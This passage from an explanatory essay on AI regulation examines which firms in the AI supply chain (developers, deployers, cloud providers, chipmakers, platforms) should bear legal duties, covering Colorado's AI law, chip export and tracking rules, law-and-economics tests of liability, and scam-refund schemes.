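The 2026 law voids any contract term that makes a developer or deployer cover liability for the other's part in discrimination. The 2024 act had no such ban. Under the new law, neither a developer nor a bank using its system can pass its share of the liability to the other, though both may still buy insurance.

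The ban has gaps. It covers claims under Colorado's discrimination laws, so it doesn't appear to stop the developer from making the bank cover a claim under federal lending law or a penalty for poor documentation. It also doesn't apply if the developer supplied the required documentation and the deployer used the tool in a way the developer never intended or agreed to. A developer can protect itself by describing the permitted use narrowly. If the contract says that a loan officer must review every refusal, and the bank lets the tool refuse people automatically, the developer can argue that it owes nothing and that its indemnity is valid. That argument is reasonable if the developer sold the tool for supervised use, but much less so if it knew that none of its customers could afford the loan officers.

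A usage policy matters even more for a general-purpose chatbot. The 2026 law leaves out chatbots that answer questions or generate content if nobody markets, configures or intends them for important decisions and their usage policy forbids such use. Suppose the bank ignores that policy and sets up an office chatbot to score loan applicants. The law then covers the bank, which must tell the nurse about the chatbot's role. But the chatbot's supplier never sold it for lending, and the bank doesn't count as a developer because it built the scoring system only for itself. Nobody would have to give the bank any documentation. (In the EU, the bank would take on a provider's duties.)

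The supplier wouldn't acquire those duties even if it found out, because a developer's awareness of a use counts only when the developer intended and agreed to that use. In Brussels in 2022, OpenAI proposed that suppliers should stay exempt only if they took reasonable measures against forbidden uses, but Colorado's act has no such requirement.

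## Cloud providers and chipmakers: knowing the customer

Neither of Colorado's acts placed duties on the cloud provider or chipmaker behind a bank's loan-scoring tool. That was sensible, because neither company can tell whether the tool underrates immigrants. Lawmakers have instead turned to such companies to find out who is training the most powerful models and to keep Chinese companies from using advanced American chips.

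### What an order for chips reveals

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues for regulating computing power because chips are physical objects that a supplier can count and refuse to sell, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. There are also few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use for training, TSMC makes them, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out most of the world's cloud computing.

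Cloud providers meter what they rent, so a large training run is hard to hide from them. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers have used since 2023, can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a training run typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's laws, would take about 70 million chip-hours, or a month on 100,000 chips.

The provider knows who pays for those chips, and can measure how much power they draw and how much data passes between them. Weeks of steady traffic among thousands of chips suggest training, while traffic that rises and falls with the working day suggests a finished model answering its users. But the provider normally can't read the customer's data or code. Its contracts usually forbid it to look, and hospitals and banks wouldn't rent computers from it otherwise. Some newer chips keep data encrypted while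 they process it. A provider may therefore know that someone is training a very large model without knowing whether it is meant to design medicines or write malware.

The chipmaker usually knows less. It sells to server makers and distributors, and the chips may change hands several times after that.

Customers can also split their work between providers, or rent through shell companies. Splitting a large training run is difficult because the chips must constantly exchange results and the connections between separate clouds are slow, although researchers are getting better at it. Running a finished model across several providers is easy because each copy runs independently.

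American officials and legislators have nevertheless tried repeatedly to give these suppliers duties.

| Measure | What it would require | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | Cloud providers verify foreign customers and report large training runs | Never finalised |
| SB 1047 | Operators of large computing clusters check their biggest customers | Vetoed in September 2024 |
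| GAIN AI Act | Chipmakers offer chips to American buyers before exporting them to China | Left out of the defence bill in December 2025 |
| Chip Security Act | Exported chips have a mechanism for verifying their location | Under discussion for this year's defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Gives Commerce clear power to control the renting of chips | Passed by the House in January 2026, not by the Senate |
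| Cloud Security Act | Lets cloud providers report suspected misuse | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Commerce Department rule on remote access | Licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | In force since 19 November 2026 |

### Checking names

The January 2024 proposal would have required American cloud providers to record each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses, and to find out who ultimately owned any corporate customer. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have needed similar checks. If a provider learned that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks, it would have had 15 days to tell the Commerce Department. Providers would also have had to ask American customers for some information to work out which customers were foreign, much as app stores have to check adults to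 identify children.

Trade groups for cloud and hosting companies objected that foreign customers would switch to foreign suppliers, that the checks could conflict with privacy laws abroad, and that small providers would struggle with paperwork. Carl Szabo, general counsel of NetChoice, said the duty to report training runs could deter international collaboration. The argument about foreign suppliers is strong for ordinary hosting, because a shop in Lyon can rent a server from a French company in minutes. It is much weaker for a customer who needs 50,000 Nvidia chips, since few companies outside the United States could supply them.

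President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting duty in January 2025, and Commerce never issued a final rule. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes the latest proposal, the Cloud Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar. It would allow cloud providers to tell Commerce about suspected misuse but not require them to. That permission would help because federal privacy law restricts what a provider can tell the government about its customers. But a provider may lose a large account if it reports a suspicious customer.

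SB 1047, the Californian bill on frontier models, would have covered American customers as well. Its rules applied to clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s. When a customer used enough computing power to train a model that the bill covered, the operator had to:

- record the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose,
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model,
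- keep records of access for seven years and show them to the attorney general on request, and
- be able to shut down everything the customer was running on its machines.

SB 1047 would not have required cluster operators to judge whether a customer's model was safe, which they could not have done. The attorney general could have used their customer records to find a developer that had ignored the bill. But the penalties were small. A first violation would have cost an operator at most $50,000, which a customer renting 100,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour pays every 15 minutes. SB 53, which California passed a year later, has no duties for cluster operators.

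### Microsoft asks for a licence

The idea of checking foreign cloud customers' identities dates from January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules for it. Microsoft proposed a broader scheme in May 2023. *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* divided AI into applications, models and data centres, and proposed rules for all three. Regulators would mostly apply existing law to applications, while developers of the most capable models and operators of the data centres that ran them would need licences. Microsoft also adapted the rule that banks must know their customers. A developer would have to know which cloud its model ran on, the company closest to the customers would have to know who they were, and people would be able to tell when AI had made content.

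The year before, Microsoft had told the Czech government that the EU's AI Act didn't need a section on general-purpose AI. ChatGPT had appeared in between, and Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI. By then the company had large businesses at all three layers, so it couldn't escape regulation by moving a duty from one layer to another.

Microsoft's licensing proposal is weak evidence of a plan to exclude competitors, though many critics of AI licensing suspected one at the time. A company may volunteer for a duty that would cost its competitors more, a strategy known as raising rivals' costs. Microsoft already employed thousands of security specialists and had long experience of government audits, while a new cloud company with 200 employees would have needed to hire people before it could apply for a licence. But licensing also lets the government refuse a licence, and Microsoft had more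 to lose from a refusal than any start-up did.

A second reason to volunteer is to influence the design of a duty that seems likely to come anyway. Legislators who know little about data centres need a first draft, and the company that supplies it can include the checks it already performs and leave out those it can't. Microsoft's cloud business, for example, already collected much of the customer information that its blueprint proposed to require.

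### Where the chip is

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop chip smuggling. American companies can't sell their most advanced chips to China without a licence, but a buyer in a third country can receive them lawfully and then ship them to China. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China.

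One way to catch this is to time a chip's reply to a message. A server in Singapore sends the message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away, so one registered in Kuala Lumpur could be where its owner says it is. From Shanghai, the reply would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can only delay a reply, so a chip can't appear closer than it is. If the chip doesn't reply, someone must find out whether the owner has smuggled it or merely unplugged it.

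Nvidia opposed building controls into chips. In August 2025 it said that its products "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). This is a good argument against a remote off switch, but a weaker one against the Chip Security Act's central requirement that chips report their location, which they can do without letting anyone turn them off.

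The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, argued in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review interview in which Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, recalled the private reaction of Nvidia's staff as "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine. Both statements could be true, because the association also speaks for chipmakers that may be less prepared than Nvidia.

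Some companies want the duty because they would sell the technology needed to comply with it. GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, which develop location technology, wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill and acknowledged that they would benefit. They argued that reliable verification would speed up export approvals and so increase chip sales. *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik summarizes an NBC report, describes the letter.

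The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a milder version of the bill in March. Commerce would have a year after the bill became law to require a security mechanism, and could choose periodic inspections of the buyer's site instead of signals from the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and "periodic" inspections don't have to be a surprise. She expects the final text of the defence bill, which may include the Chip Security Act, this month.

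### Nvidia changes its position

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that shows where each chip is. Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

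The timing suggests political pressure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to begin three days of congressional hearings the next day, where legislators wanted to ask about reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China. Huang had just returned to the job, 11 days after resigning over revelations about his private life. Stepansky writes in *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) that the scandal had increased scrutiny of Nvidia's influence in Washington and of Commerce's enforcement.

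Nvidia volunteered for a duty that its customers will mostly carry out. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool is free, so the main burden on a Malaysian cloud company will be running it and losing some privacy. The new requirement doesn't cover American cloud companies, which include Nvidia's largest customers. If Commerce's auditors accept the tool's records, Nvidia can also offer the tool as a working alternative to any stricter mechanism, designed by others, that Congress considers.

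Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the millions the company has sold. But the tool has existed since 2025, which makes it harder for the industry association to call tracking infeasible.

### Renting what China can't buy

Tracking doesn't stop a Chinese company from using chips that stay where they should. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia buys 2,000 H100s and rents 1,000 of them to a firm in Singapore whose parent company is headquartered in Shenzhen. Fleet Intelligence would correctly show all 2,000 chips in Malaysia. Stepansky describes the tool as verifying the location of the chips' users, but Nvidia says in its statement only that it verifies the chips. The Malaysian company has to find out who owns the Singaporean firm.

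Commerce tried to close this gap with a rule in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule should prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called the rule "an important step", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

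The rule controls the chips rather than the rental. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of a performance measure on which an H100 scores about 15,800, or roughly 760 H100s. The Singaporean firm's 1,000 chips exceed it. If the Malaysian company was already renting them out before the rule, it has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

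The threshold is far lower than the ones in the laws on frontier models. A company with 760 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The rule therefore also restricts Chinese companies that want to train much smaller models or just run a model.

American export law defines "knowledge" more broadly than the children's privacy rules do. It includes being aware that something is highly probable and deliberately avoiding the facts, so a chip seller can't protect itself by never asking about the Malaysian company's tenants. But Commerce counts data centres together only if their operators have linked them to work as one system, so the Singaporean firm could rent 700 chips in each of five unconnected data centres. It would have 3,500 chips, and if none of the data centres had other Chinese customers, none would reach the threshold.

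The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but mostly exempts companies with American headquarters, subject to reporting. Amazon can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a local competitor. Commerce has a reason for the distinction, because it can investigate and punish an American company more easily than a Malaysian one. But the exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage whether or not they asked for it.

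Because the rule covers exports and transfers abroad, it doesn't appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22, would fill this gap by letting Commerce control remote access. It would also strengthen the November rule against a legal challenge, since existing export law deals mainly with goods, software and technology, and only loosely with services. Nvidia now says it supports giving the rule a basis in statute, even though Chinese tenants abroad create demand for its chips. Commerce will take comments on the rule until 19 January, so cloud companies' objections may become clearer then.

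### Who may buy first

The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren got it into the Senate's version of the defence bill in October 2025. Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve others and that the bill addressed a problem that did not exist.

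*The Wall Street Journal* reported that November that Microsoft had publicly endorsed the bill Nvidia opposed, and that officials in Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff they supported it. Both companies buy enormous numbers of Nvidia's chips and compete with Chinese cloud companies, so they would have benefited from a duty imposed on their supplier. If Nvidia was right that American customers never had to wait, priority would have been worth little to Amazon and Microsoft, and would have burdened Nvidia with little beyond paperwork and delayed exports. Their support suggests that they expected shortages, or at least saw no harm in slowing down their Chinese competitors.

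Congress dropped the provision that December. A year later, in a November statement, Nvidia said it "has always supported first and best access" for customers in the United States and allied countries. This doesn't strictly contradict its earlier position, because a company can favour a practice while opposing a law that requires it. Nvidia also expressed confidence in Congress to decide which chips may go to countries of concern and in what quantities. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that only two months earlier, the two companies were lobbying the Trump administration to remove or soften limits on chip exports in this year's defence bill. One target was the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China as it can block arms sales.

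### Is a cloud provider like a bank?

Supporters of customer checks often point to banks, which must verify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar system for computing power in 2023. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Egan and colleagues set out four roles for a provider: it could protect developers' models from theft, keep records, verify what customers told regulators, and enforce the rules by cutting off access. They think a provider could do much of this with the technical and billing data it already collects, without reading customers' code.

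The comparison with banking works well for evasion. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and people who want to avoid a report make several smaller deposits. Congress made this splitting a crime in itself. Lawmakers could treat a company that rents 700 chips in each of five data centres the same way, though a regulator would need records from all five to notice it.

The comparison with banking works less well for reporting suspicious activity. A bank can see who receives a payment and compare it with known patterns of money laundering. A cloud provider sees only that tens of thousands of chips are busy, and from that a dangerous model looks much like a harmless one. A regulator could use the provider's reports to decide whom to question, but the reports would rarely establish that anyone had done something wrong.

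Critics also doubt that the banks' system is worth copying. Ronald Pol estimated in 2020 that measures against money laundering affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost banks and others more than a hundred times what governments recover. Banks have also closed the accounts of charities that work in war zones, because checking them costs more than they bring in. A cloud provider facing heavy penalties might turn away a Kenyan start-up for the same reason. Cutting off a whole account can also stop a customer's lawful work, as blocking a shared internet address does.

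These objections are strongest against the January 2024 proposal, which covered every foreign customer, including someone renting a single server for a blog. Egan and Heim wanted checks only on customers using enough computing power to train the most advanced models. Few companies can afford that much, so a provider could visit each of them, which no bank could do for all its account holders. The November rule, with its threshold of about 760 chips, will test a system between the two.

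## Which layer should carry a duty: tests from law and economics

Nearly every firm in these disputes has argued that another layer is better placed to act. Since the 1970s, lawyers and economists have developed ways to check such claims, mostly in work on road accidents, dangerous products and fraud.

### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cheapest cost avoider, whoever could have prevented an accident at the lowest cost, should pay for it. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain the reasoning in a survey of accident law. If negotiating cost nothing, everyone an accident might affect would agree in advance to have the cheapest avoider prevent it. Strangers can't negotiate this way, so a court should reach the same result for them.

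The rule suits accidents that one party can prevent alone. If two parties need to take care, making one bear the whole loss lets the other be careless.

Judges and legislators seldom know what prevention would cost each firm. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed an easier question, which is who can best compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and act on the answer. A court that makes the firm in that position liable doesn't have to do the calculation. The firm has good reason to calculate accurately because it pays for its own mistakes, whereas a lobbyist who gives a legislature the same figures has a reason to exaggerate them.

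The economist Mario Rizzo thinks courts can't find the cheapest avoider. According to *The Economics of Strict Liability*, a summary of his argument, technology changes too fast and nobody has an objective measure of social cost. Rizzo prefers strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, because courts can apply it without comparing anyone's costs. His objection is serious for AI, where a new testing tool can change the comparison within months. But some differences between firms are too large for such changes to matter. For example, a cloud provider that can't read a chatbot's conversations is unlikely to become the best firm to correct them.

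### A hospital chatbot

Suppose a hospital company in Ohio gives heart patients a chatbot that answers questions about their medicines. The company licenses the model from a developer and runs the chatbot on rented cloud computers. If nobody takes precautions, wrong answers will cause $10 million of harm a year. (All these numbers are invented.) Each firm can do something about it:

- The developer can retrain the model to stop confusing drugs with similar names. This costs $2 million and prevents $4 million of harm.
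- The hospital can connect the chatbot to patients' records and send risky questions to a nurse. This costs $3 million and prevents $6 million of harm.
- The cloud provider can take complaints and suspend the chatbot when too many arrive. This costs $1 million and prevents $0.5 million of harm.

If the developer and the hospital both act, they catch some of the same mistakes, so together they prevent $9 million of harm instead of $10 million.

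| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Harm that remains | Total | Total if the hospital can't inspect the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| Cloud provider | $1m | $9.5m | $10.5m | $10.5m |
| Developer | $2m | $6m | $8m | $8m |
| Hospital | $3m | $4m | $7m | $9m |
| Developer and hospital | $5m | $1m | $6m | $9m |

The cloud provider can take the cheapest precaution, but requiring that precaution would be worse than doing nothing. A firm that says another layer could act more cheaply should also have to say how much harm that layer's action would prevent.

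If the law can give the duty to only one firm, it should choose the hospital. Giving duties to both the hospital and the developer is better, because the developer would then spend $2 million to prevent a further $3 million of harm. The developer's spending is worth the cost only if less than $2 million of the harm it prevents is harm the hospital would have prevented anyway.

Now suppose the developer won't share its test results or let the hospital inspect the model. The hospital's staff don't know which drugs the model confuses, so they find only the more obvious mistakes. They still spend $3 million but prevent only $4 million of harm, and the developer could have prevented half of that itself. The developer is now the best choice. Making the hospital act as well would waste $1 million, because it would spend $3 million to prevent $2 million of additional harm.

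Sharing the developer's test results may be cheaper than moving the duty. If the developer could hand them over for $100,000, both firms could take their original precautions and the total cost would fall to $6.1 million.

Sharing information doesn't always work. Reed and colleagues point out that a supplier may not know it has created a risk, or that the risk may arise only when several firms' technologies interact.

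A developer can defend a product's failures by pointing out that customers were free to adapt it. One tool for predicting sepsis made significantly more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) quotes the developer's spokesperson as saying that customers could tailor the tool to their own practice. That defence is reasonable only if the customers had enough information to know what to change.

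### Firms that can't pay, and firms that share the bill

A legislature could order the developer and the hospital to take these precautions. If it relies on the threat of damages instead, the result depends on how much money each firm has and how the law divides the loss.

Suppose only the hospital can act, and it has $4 million. Under strict liability, it loses everything whether or not it takes precautions, because spending $3 million on them would still leave $4 million of harm to pay for. It therefore has no financial reason to take them. Under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it was careless, the hospital can spend the $3 million, avoid liability and keep $1 million. Schäfer and Schönenberger explain that a negligence rule can still give a firm a reason to be careful when it can't pay for all the harm, provided it would lose more by being careless.

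If the hospital has less than $3 million, it can't afford the precautions under either rule. Compulsory insurance would help, and so would joint and several liability, which lets victims recover the hospital's share from a richer firm.

Dividing the loss in fixed shares causes a different problem. Suppose both firms are rich, and the law makes each pay half of any harm. The developer's $2 million precaution prevents at most $4 million of harm, so it saves the developer at most $2 million. The hospital's $3 million precaution saves the hospital at most $3 million. Each firm can at best break even, so neither has a financial reason to act, although society would be $4 million better off if both did.

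A rule based on fault gives the hospital and the developer better incentives. If the hospital takes its precautions and the developer doesn't, the court can charge the developer for the remaining $4 million of harm, which is twice what its precautions would have cost. If only the hospital is careless, it pays $6 million to save $3 million. Both firms therefore have reason to take care, but the court has to know what care to expect from each, so Rizzo's objection applies here too.

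### When a safety rule makes a product less safe

Regulators can also set a minimum standard without waiting for harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to analyze what happens when such a standard applies to different firms in an AI supply chain.

Their game has a general-purpose developer and a specialist, such as the hospital, that adapts its model:

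1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for one or both firms.
2. The firms agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model to a safety level of its choice.
4. The specialist can make it safer, and the finished product earns revenue.

In the simplest version, the product's revenue equals its final safety level. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so adding 0.2 costs four times as much as adding 0.1. The table shows what happens when the firms share the revenue equally.

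| Minimum standard | Safety the developer supplies | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives, so if the developer does less, the finished product is less safe and the developer loses revenue. If a rule requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the developer can do no safety work, because the specialist has to make up the difference and still earns a tiny profit. The developer saves the whole cost of its safety work and loses very little revenue.

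In the example with a standard of 0.49, safety falls by only 2%. With an even split, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and a standard of 0.38 lowers it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the game, some weak standard for the specialist will backfire whenever both firms receive part of the revenue. They also prove that a standard can't backfire if it is at least as high as the safety level the firms would have reached without it.

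Rules for both firms can make the product safer and the firms richer. Each firm would benefit if both invested more, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so. Regulation makes that promise binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be one reason companies ask for regulation.

The result depends heavily on assuming that safer products earn more money. If a hospital's wrong answers don't reduce its revenue, neither firm will spend anything on safety without a rule, and even a weak standard will help. The proof also assumes that costs rise with the square of the safety added, or in a similar way, and that everyone complies. The specialist must also be able to make up for whatever safety work the developer leaves out, which a hospital often couldn't do without access to the model.

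In an example with three specialists, Laufer and colleagues found that regulating only the specialists made two of the three products less safe. The example doesn't show how often this happens in practice, and a developer with thousands of customers might not redesign its model just because one group faces a new rule. Still, the result gives regulators a reason to check what developers are already doing before setting a low standard for their customers.

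### Which firms were involved when AI caused harm

Often one company both develops and uses an AI system, although the hospital example and the game assume that separate companies do. Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from news reports. In almost 45% of them, the same organisation had developed and deployed the system. Typical cases were Tesla crashes and recommendations by social media companies. In 9.4% of incidents, the database identified neither the developer nor the deployer, and 80% of these involved deepfakes.

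Having one obvious company to blame didn't make a recorded response more likely. Companies that both developed and deployed the system accounted for almost 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with a response, and many of those responses came from victims or politicians. This comparison covers just 48 incidents, so it is weak evidence about companies' behaviour in general.

For *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents from three databases and compared 1,901 of them with companies' filings to the US securities regulator. Including suppliers further up the chain, such as the developer of a model inside another company's product, added only 53 incidents. This figure may understate how often upstream firms contribute to harm, because news reports may not name the model a product uses and the comparison leaves out companies that don't file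 with the regulator, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

Companies had warned investors about the relevant kind of risk before 58% of incidents involving AI systems they supplied but didn't deploy, compared with 24% for systems they only deployed. This fits the idea that suppliers know more about their products' weaknesses than deployers do. But Allmendinger and colleagues note that deployers may cover AI under general warnings about defective products.

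Neither collection is a representative sample of AI harms, because both depend on what journalists report and over-represent large companies and stories in English. They are more useful for showing where victims have nobody to hold liable under the ordinary rules. In 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents involving malicious use, Allmendinger and colleagues found no company that had supplied or deployed the AI. Scammers are hard to find and may have spent the money, so victims look for someone else who could have prevented the scam.

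### When a gatekeeper should be liable

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish people for misconduct they didn't commit but could have prevented. His main examples were the lawyers and accountants of dishonest companies. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applies his four conditions to the internet:

1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties can't deter the people responsible.
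2. Gatekeepers don't have enough reason of their own to stop it.
3. They can and will stop it reliably, even if wrongdoers try to go elsewhere.
4. The law can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent people. He distinguished whistleblowers, who report misconduct, from bouncers, who turn wrongdoers away, and chaperones, who supervise them over time. The distinction is useful because a firm may be good at only one of these jobs. A cloud provider can report a suspicious customer, and an app store can refuse a download, but only a chatbot company can supervise a conversation.

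The legal scholar Assaf Hamdani argues that strict liability makes online gatekeepers too cautious. Suppose a cloud provider earns $10,000 a year from a biology company and thinks there is a 1% chance the company will cause $2 million of harm. If the provider had to pay for all of that harm, its expected bill would be $20,000, so it would close the account even if the company's research was worth $500,000 to other people. A narrower duty, such as acting on a specific warning, would reduce this problem but miss wrongdoing that nobody reports.

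The law can also discourage firms from becoming gatekeepers. In 1991 an American court ruled that the online service CompuServe wasn't liable for a defamatory newsletter, because it didn't screen what its users uploaded. In 1995 another court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher, with more responsibility for what users wrote, because it screened messages. Under these rulings, a service could reduce its legal risk by checking less. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision the following year.

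### Who repays the victim of a scam

Payment fraud is a practical test of these ideas because several countries have written rules for dividing the loss. Suppose a woman in Leeds sees a deepfake advertisement on Facebook in which a television presenter recommends an investment. She transfers £10,000 to the scammer, who uses a different bank. Meta could have rejected the advertisement, her bank could have questioned the payment, and the scammer's bank could have noticed that its customer was collecting money from strangers.

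Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of this kind of scam up to £85,000, unless the victim was grossly negligent. The sending and receiving banks split the refund equally. Her bank may keep back £100, so she gets at least £9,900. Each bank pays at least £4,950, and Meta pays nothing.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which began that December, sets the order in which firms are liable. It covers phishing scams in which a criminal steals someone's login details and uses them to make a payment without permission, so it wouldn't help the woman in Leeds. If the bank failed in one of its listed duties, such as sending immediate payment alerts, it bears the whole loss. If the bank met its duties but the telecom firm failed in one of its own, such as blocking text messages with known malicious links, the telecom firm pays. If both met their duties, the customer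 bears the loss.

EU negotiators agreed on another formula in November 2025. A bank will have to refund a customer who was tricked by someone pretending to be that bank. The bank can recover the refund from an online platform that had been told about the fraudulent content and didn't remove it.

| | Who pays | What the formula encourages |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Sending and receiving banks, half each | Both banks prevent fraud, but each saves only half of the loss it prevents |
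| Singapore | Bank, then telecom firm, then customer | Firms meet their listed duties, but gain little from doing more |
| EU | Bank, which can recover the money from a platform that ignored a warning | Banks report scams quickly, and platforms act on the reports |

The British formula, like any fixed split, can discourage worthwhile spending on prevention. If a receiving bank could prevent £5 million of fraud by spending £3 million on better checks, it would save only £2.5 million in refunds. But receiving banks previously paid very little of the cost, so half is a large improvement. Singapore's order of liability gives banks a stronger incentive, but a telecom firm that let a malicious message through pays nothing if the bank also made a mistake.

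British banks have long wanted technology companies to share the cost of compensating victims. Their trade association, UK Finance, says that about 70% of these scams in 2024 began online. Those cases caused only about 30% of the losses, because many involved small purchases that never arrived. In October 2024 the financial technology company Revolut criticised Meta for offering to share information about scams but not to compensate victims, and said that platforms have no incentive to act if they don't pay. Banks have an obvious interest in making this argument.

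Meta replied that companies need to fight fraud together, and pointed to its exchange of information with British banks. In Brussels, trade groups argued that liability would push platforms to monitor everything users post, which EU law doesn't allow governments to require. Under the final deal, a platform has to act only after a warning, which largely removes that objection but also gives the platform little reason to look for scams before anyone complains.

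Platforms may have too little incentive of their own to look for scam advertisements. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had internally projected earning about 10% of its 2024 revenue from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad. Even if the true share was much lower, Meta earned money from scam advertisements while banks and their customers bore the losses, which supports the banks' case under Kraakman's second condition. His third condition is harder to satisfy, because a scammer whom Meta turns away can send text messages instead.

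Britain's rule has helped victims. In its first three months, banks returned 86% of the money lost to the scams it covered, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. Its effect on preventing fraud is less clear. UK Finance reported 8% fewer cases of this type in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but losses rose by 12%. Singapore's total scam losses fell by about 13% over the same period, but most victims there make the transfer themselves, so the country's framework doesn't cover them. The EU's rule isn't in force yet, so no platform has had to repay a bank under it.
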